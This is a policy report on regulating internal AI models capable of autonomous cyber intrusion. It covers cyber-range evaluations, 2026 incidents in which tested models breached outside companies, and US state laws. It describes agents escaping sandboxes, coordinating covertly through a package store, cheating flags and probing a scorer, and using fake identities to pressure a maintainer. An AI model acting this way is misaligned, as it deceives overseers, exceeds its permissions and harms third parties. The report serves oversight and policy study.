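# Should internal AI models capable of autonomous cyber intrusion be regulated differently from public models?

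## What is an internal model, and can one break into computer systems by itself?

An internal AI model is one that only its developer, and perhaps a few invited outsiders, can use. A public model is one that customers or the general public can use or download. Every public model begins as an internal one, and some models are never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares American and European rules for frontier models, those among the most capable of their time, and finds that the rules focus mainly on systems offered to outside users.

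The question of whether internal models need their own rules became practical in 2026, when models began to complete whole computer attacks with no person directing the steps. That July, OpenAI models that were being tested internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### From training to release

The stages a model goes through are easiest to follow for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, because Anthropic published a long system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for it.

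A developer trains a model first on vast amounts of text, then on feedback and practice tasks. Anthropic saved "snapshots" of Mythos Preview during training and also had a "helpful only" version without safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from doing harm). Normally only the developer's staff can use a model at this stage.

People outside the company first get access to a model during capability evaluation, which tests what the model can do. Anthropic ran many tests itself and also gave the model to external groups, including government organisations, to test its abilities in areas such as cyberattack and weapons. One of these groups was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

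Next, the company's own staff start using the model. Anthropic was worried that Mythos Preview might damage internal systems, so it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, its first such review. The model passed, and staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic wrote in a separate risk report that they came to use it heavily for coding, generating data and running agents, which are AI programs that plan and act over many steps. The review was too short to find the model's worst behaviour. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports that the most concerning actions came to light only afterwards, during monitored internal use.

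Anthropic then gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity only, and did not put it on general sale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar plan for the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, which would go first to a small group of "alpha testers" and then to members of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

After public release, anyone with an account can use the model, usually on the developer's servers with the developer's safeguards on. Some developers also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

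*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only by the organisation that developed it. By that definition, Mythos Preview stopped being purely internal when the first partner gained access, although the public still could not use it.

Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words but also distinguish deployment from development. They count a system as internally deployed once it is performing tasks and generating value within the company; before that, it is still in development. Read strictly, this excludes a model taking a hacking test, because it isn't doing work for anyone. The models that got into Hugging Face were taking such a test, so a rule that starts at internal deployment could miss the case that has done most to raise the question of whether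 internal models need different rules.

### How internal versions differ from public ones

An internal model may have the same weights as a public one and differ only in the set-up around them. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a single model. A law that regulates "models" may therefore have to specify which configuration it covers.

Safeguards are the most obvious difference. Developers train public versions to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and usage restrictions. Kwon and Casper write that researchers inside the company often use helpful-only versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research and the users are known employees.

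Internal and public models also differ in their permissions. An outside customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, but an internal research system may be able to read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Its users also have more access. Customers reach a public model through a metered and logged interface, while some employees can rewrite the internal system's standing instructions or connect it to new tools. An employee could use such a system to cause harm deliberately, or cause it by accident with a badly written instruction.

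Internal versions do not necessarily have less protection than public ones. Stix and colleagues conceded in 2025 that outsiders knew very little about how companies ran their internal systems, but companies have since disclosed more. OpenAI reported that it monitors the full record of GPT-6 Astra's work, including its written reasoning, and that the model had to pass an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) before internal use could begin. OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to the public product. These are the company's own descriptions, however, and Kwon and Casper object that regulators have no independent way to check them.

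Developers have a good reason to reduce safeguards in tests. When a model refuses to attack a target, the tester learns that the refusal worked but not what the model could have done. A criminal might persuade the model to comply, or steal its weights and retrain it not to refuse. Testers therefore want to know the upper limit of the model's ability, and they try to give it what a real attacker would have. AISI gave its test agents internet access for this reason. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents used this access against real systems in a small number of runs. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, and resumed most of its evaluation work only after tightening internet controls and adding real-time monitoring.

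This practice means that a closed model is in its most dangerous form, with refusals off and attack tools available, during the tests meant to establish how dangerous it is. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI ran tests and concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. If that is right, the breach depended as much on how the model was configured as on the model itself.

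### Measuring autonomous intrusion

Autonomous cyber intrusion means that an AI model gains unauthorised access to computer systems through a series of steps that no human directs. A person may still choose the target.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from beginning to end, given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this standard. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them together, so that opening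 a web page was enough for Astra to run commands on the underlying computer.

AISI's figures come from outside the companies and go back further. Its shorter tests are self-contained problems in which a model must find and exploit a weakness, often to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level problems before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

To turn such scores into a trend, AISI estimates how long each problem would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold rise in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months,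 which is almost a sixfold rise in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. Mythos Preview solved the six longest problems, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so these tests can no longer measure the limit of its ability.

Others have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts and put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months for ordinary software engineering. AISI regards attack skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's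 *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that develops a model to program better for its own staff will therefore probably also make it better at breaking into computer systems, even if it doesn't intend to.

Short problems test single skills, but a real intrusion combines many, so AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over. "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus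 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI later received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview under the same name. It finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. A regulator relying on a single assessment at a fixed date would have recorded a noticeably weaker system than the one that existed weeks later. Kwon and Casper expect this to be a particular problem with internal models, which have no customers who need a stable version.

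By autumn AISI had a much harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12.

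Runs typically took longer than the five hours in that headline. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models began on a machine with network access and standard attack tools but no login for the company's systems. AISI told them only their goal, which was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research division. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

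### What the simulations leave out

The Last Ones had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI also gave the models access to the network at the start, which a real intruder would have had to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside, but that nobody could say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

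Zero Energy partly addresses that doubt, because it ran automated protection on its machines and separated the corporate, management and research systems from each other. But no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding. AISI had switched off one Windows defence for stored credentials because it worked badly inside the simulation, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

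However, AISI thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human steering the agent could all improve the results.

Results from tests on real products are more mixed. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, sets them challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on the hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, "Elite". That seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, though the two organisations used different standards.

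Many real networks, however, are easier to break into than a hardened range. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, and Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. So the ranges probably overstate what a model could do to a bank with analysts on duty overnight, and they are a poor guide to what it could do to an organisation that leaves passwords exposed. An internal model seems able to break into weakly defended targets and some hardened ones by itself, but it is still unknown whether it could break into targets with people actively defending them.

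All of these tests measure what a model can do when told to attack. The evidence conflicts on whether Astra would attack something nobody asked it to. OpenAI built a test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, in which a model given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. Four weeks later, AISI published a different simulation, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

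### How far ahead internal models run

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, from 24 February to 7 April 2026, before announcing it. The model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. A few other companies probably had access for part of that time. The online essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that launch partners received the model well before 7 April, partly on the ground that the announcement already included their testimonials. Ordinary customers still could not use the model after the announcement.

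OpenAI was already training Astra in July, when the Hugging Face breach led the company to pause some of that work for two weeks. In August, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out the Critical level for this "upcoming model". It confirmed the level on 1 September, while Astra was still unreleased.

Downloadable models are the last to gain these abilities. In July AISI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, and the gap has roughly held since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese model whose weights became available in November matched one that Anthropic had released in June. Special rules for internal models would thus often cover a period of weeks or months before similar abilities spread to people whom no developer supervises. But outside defenders know least about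 what is coming during that period. It may also lengthen, since Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep a growing number of their best systems internal, some for as long as they are in use.

### Three meanings of "distinct regulation"

People who want the law to treat internal models distinctly can mean quite different things by it.

Some want developers to have the same duties for internal models as for public ones, such as assessing catastrophic risk and reporting serious incidents. Regulation would treat internal models differently only in that lawmakers would have to mention internal use explicitly, because rules that take effect at a product's release do not cover it. Kwon and Casper find this gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress whose enforcement would apply only once a company releases a system externally. Two state laws on frontier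 models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do mention internal use.

Others want heavier duties for internal models because they think weaker refusals, wider permissions and the lack of outside scrutiny make an internal model more dangerous than its public version. Stix and colleagues recommend measures to companies that a legislature could turn into such duties. A company would test a model for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, before any internal use. It would also sort staff into tiers of access, set up a board to oversee internal deployment, and send government agencies a system card before its own employees started work with the model.

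The third possibility is to impose lighter duties on internal models, on the grounds that a model in a laboratory reaches fewer people than a product does and that researchers need to run dangerous versions to learn what the dangers are. The European Union's AI Act already contains a narrow exemption of this sort, for systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

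A single statute could combine all three. It might impose few duties on a developer that tests a model on machines that can't reach the internet, apply the ordinary duties once staff begin to use the model for their work, and add heavier ones when the company gives the model network access with its refusals switched off.

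## What have models under internal test done to outsiders?

The most serious known case is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a capability evaluation of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden flag as proof. Two of the models under test took part in the breach. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. The other was an OpenAI research prototype of similar size, used by only a few of the company's staff and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both ran with reduced safeguards in a test environment with no direct internet connection.

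### The decisions to carry on

Agents began misusing OpenAI's research network during training, two months before the breach. In its August technical report, OpenAI said that agents meant to work separately had started leaving each other notes in an internal store of software packages. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through the same store. That day, other agents doing unrelated work used login tokens they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. One internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but in early July those in charge of incident response still did not know how much it mattered.

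On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The activity continued until 4 July, when its volume caused the store to fail. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it with tighter access and reported the flaw to the maker of the store software. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

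The restart seems harder to defend than the decision of 27 June, because when it restarted, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure. It had closed the route they used, but by the next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

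### What the agents did

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. From 11 to 13 July agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers. They gained full control of at least one server, downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

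The prototype did most of this. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the break-ins on a different server and copied a small amount of private evaluation data to a public page. Agents also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read, and took control of a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal. Modal's own platform was unaffected. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets.

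Three researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had first said that the models were after the test's solutions, but the researchers concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already worked out the correct flags by cheating, and their messages show that they expected the scorer to check for cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the breach could not have improved any agent's result.

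Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and then continued, while others declined to take part. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact non-public material. The researchers' remit also did not cover OpenAI's handling of the earlier warnings, so OpenAI is the main source on the decisions of 27 June and 7 July.

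### From detection to disclosure

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through AI-assisted monitoring of its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that had left more than 17,000 recorded events. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and it informed the police. It did not know which model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the staff used a downloadable model, GLM-5.2. The attacking models ran without equivalent filters.

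OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its own data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in the research network led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. After sharing information with Hugging Face, they realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' involvement on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended.

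The announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like an upcoming product. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the second model was an internal-only prototype it had never intended to release. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had left open whether other models took part. The August report lists only two models as involved in the Hugging Face breach, although a third, an internal model from the same family as Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's package store on 19 July.

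OpenAI had shut down the prototype's workloads by 23 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and models derived from it. It kept the weights in restricted storage. On 29 July, a day after saying publicly that it had deactivated the prototype, OpenAI found another version from the same family and shut it down too.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August. The subpoena does not settle whether any law had required OpenAI to report the breach.

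### Other models that went out of bounds

On 20 July, the day before it acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed a milder case that did not involve a hacking test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built for long tasks, that was trying to beat a public record for training a small language model in few steps. The model was instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace, but the competition's rules called for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox, then followed the competition's rules and posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it.

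OpenAI paused internal access to that model, added monitoring of whole sessions rather than single actions, then restored limited access. The blogger thezvi welcomed the pause but warned that a developer who patches one failure after another is "sitting on a time bomb".

Most of the remaining cases involve Irregular, the outside testing firm. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, all in an environment supplied by Irregular, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models lacked the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public versions, though they kept their safety training.

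The three models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company, reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data, and carried on even after identifying the system as real in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company. A research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend this model for general release. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed anything.

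Meta's case is similar but much less well documented. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models also broke into a real website during Irregular's tests because the site's address happened to match the name of a fictional target.

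UK AISI, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber test in late July. In 10 of them, models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, although the two models had made a similar number of runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

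Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was a public model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its release date as 16 July, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Moonshot has since published the weights. During a test by the security firm Frontier Security, the model reached the internet and downloaded the answer key from GitHub. It did not hack anyone, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

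| Case | Release status | Safeguards | Outside harm | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | One public model, one internal prototype | Reduced; no live monitoring of the models' reasoning | Private code, data and credentials taken; other services' accounts misused | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI model on GitHub | Internal | Sandbox and some monitoring | None apparent; rivals reused the result | Apparently OpenAI |
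| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | In pre-deployment testing, according to Axios | Apparently reduced | One company breached and its systems changed | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Irregular's test | Restricted release | Safety training kept; filters and monitoring off | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; one company breached | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Restricted release | Cyber filters off | Attempted code tampering and deception; no evidence of lasting harm | AISI |
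| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Public, downloadable | Depend on whoever runs it | None reported | Frontier Security |

### Internal status or configuration errors?

Some people conclude from these cases that the danger came from the models being internal. UK AISI leans toward this view in its report, warning that harm can come from capable agents in "an internal research or privileged-access setting" as well as from misuse of public models. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta questioning its "internal deployment safeguards", even though an outside firm had been running the test.

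The best evidence for this view is that OpenAI protected its products better than its tests. The company admits that it had not extended its public safeguards to all internal evaluations. It later found that giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident.

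In July, OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. Anthropic found a similar gap, writing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

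However, being unreleased can't be what made the models dangerous. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the Hugging Face breach, although the agents involved ran without the filters that customers' versions have. Mythos 5 misbehaved at AISI in late July, after Anthropic had released it to selected partners, who also use it without cyber safeguards. AISI and Irregular are not AI developers. A much smaller operation can have the same problem. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Xbow, a company whose agents test clients' security, once forgot to switch on its guardrails in a lab test, and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials.

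These facts fit better with the other common explanation, that ordinary configuration errors caused the incidents. One mistake at Irregular seems to account for incidents at three competing developers. Irregular told Semafor that nothing in its tests amounted to a "sandbox escape" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026). Anthropic at first similarly described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

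In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that Irregular counted the cases as one incident because they shared a cause, while elsewhere describing the internet-access problem as affecting many incidents. Irregular also gave no total, so outsiders can't tell how much damage the mistake did.

Configuration errors do not explain the Hugging Face breach well. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Staff then had two chances to stop and took neither. AISI chose to allow open internet access, and other testers may well keep doing the same. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular considers internet access necessary for testing cyber ability fully. A misconfigured network also cannot explain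 why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after identifying it as real.

By 31 August Anthropic had changed its assessment and blamed a failure of operational security together with two alignment failures: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks it could cheat on. The model then broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated outside companies, which Anthropic's public models did not do to the same degree. OpenAI likewise found that the prototype's attempts to probe its surroundings had increased over one of its training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts.

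If training is part of the cause, a model can carry the same tendencies into public release, where safeguards restrain them. In every case where a model broke into someone else's systems, those safeguards were partly or wholly off. Models mostly run this way when developers and their contractors test them, but the model being tested can be a released one as easily as an unreleased one. A rule limited to unreleased models would have covered OpenAI's prototype but missed GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the same evaluation.

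## What do American laws require of a model that is never released?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. Congress has not, although bills are pending. All three state laws cover unreleased models, but they require less for those models than for released ones, and they keep most of the resulting information from the public.

Only California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before the intrusion began. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it also takes effect on 1 January 2027,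 but many of its duties start only in 2028.

### Which duties begin at release

The three laws share most of their wording. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have most of the duties. These definitions don't depend on release, so OpenAI's research prototype was presumably a frontier model from the start.

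Other duties do depend on release. AGORA's archived copy of the enacted *California SB 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. Giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A developer that sends a model to AISI or Irregular for testing has not deployed it, whatever happens during the test. Anthropic probably did deploy Mythos Preview when it gave its first partners access.

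A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer does not have to publish this report for a model it never deploys.

The main duty that applies to internal models is for large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk across all their frontier models. Three of the framework's ten required topics concern models that nobody outside the company can use: how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, how it manages risks from internal use (including a model getting around oversight), and how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The company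 decides what to promise in the framework, but it must then keep those promises.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agency agrees to |
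| Express power to share those summaries with other authorities | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Company must file a statement before developing a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

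The filing requirement comes closest to a duty that starts with training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so New York will learn which companies are building frontier models but not which models they have.

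### What counts as "extensive" internal use

None of the three laws defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper criticised this gap in the California and New York laws before Illinois copied the word. It could refer to the number of employees using a model, the computing power it consumes or the number of agents running at once, and these measures can conflict. For example, only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, but it was running in an evaluation where about 1,200 agents shared a message board.

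It is also unclear whether testing a model counts as "internal use". The framework's topic on internal risks does not contain the word "extensively", so even light use should fall under it. However, the definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's development, storage, use and deployment separately, so a company could argue that capability evaluations belong to development. The better reading is probably that running a model on 898 hacking tasks counts as use.

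Each developer writes its own framework, so it answers both questions first. If California disagrees, its attorney general has to sue. The laws also set no minimum for the review that should come before extensive use. Their wording seems to cover a step like Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, which missed the model's worst behaviour.

### Confidential summaries and weak checks

Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of "any assessment" they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, these go to the Office of Emergency Services. The word "any" weakens the duty, because the laws do not prescribe how thorough an assessment must be. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article first published by the legal site Lawfare, Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn that tying a reporting duty to assessments without minimum standards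 gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously, or not at all. A company could hardly skip assessments, since its framework must explain how it assesses internal use, but it could make them cursory.

California lawmakers took risk assessments of internally used models out of SB 53's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the bill's final passage, lists this among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Other changes dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

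SB 53 exempts the summaries from public records requests and lets only officials with a specific need to know read them. The legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is fair for a report describing how an unreleased model breaks into systems. But SB 53 already lets developers redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, and lawmakers could have applied the same rule to the summaries.

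California and Illinois can pass incident reports to the federal government, but they have no equivalent power to share the internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, because federal agencies would have to deal with any national security problem that the summaries revealed. New York avoided the problem by letting its office share the summaries with other government bodies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* partly addresses Kwon and Casper's objection that regulators cannot independently check what companies say. From 2028, it requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the company, although the company pays the fee. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and the statute's transparency rules,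 but not whether the framework was adequate.

Employees are another possible source of information. California and Illinois protect employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. Late amendments to California's bill removed this protection for contractors, but outside firms do much of the most dangerous testing.

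The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define using the same four categories. Arnold and Llerena applied those categories to the Hugging Face breach shortly after OpenAI announced that its models were involved, and found that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

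The first category is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury. The agents took private code, data and credentials from Hugging Face, but nobody was hurt.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks like this breach, but it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach came nowhere near either threshold.

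The third is loss of control of a model causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents, but again there was no injury. Late amendments limited certain incident categories to events that cause actual harm, according to the California committee's analysis. A category for loss of control without injury might well have covered the breach.

The remaining category, the fourth, requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

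Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception is stronger now that the METR and Redwood researchers have found that the agents, which had cheated, were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. That looks like an attempt to deceive OpenAI, though a lawyer could dispute whether a test scorer counts as "controls or monitoring".

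The condition about evaluations is easier to meet, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, not to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on an outside company.

Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm somewhat, while this incident caused limited financial loss and no injury. The agents took over at least one of a company's production servers without direction, which is arguably exactly the type of conduct the statute is meant to prevent. But the link between that conduct and 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is still speculative, and OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had nothing to report.

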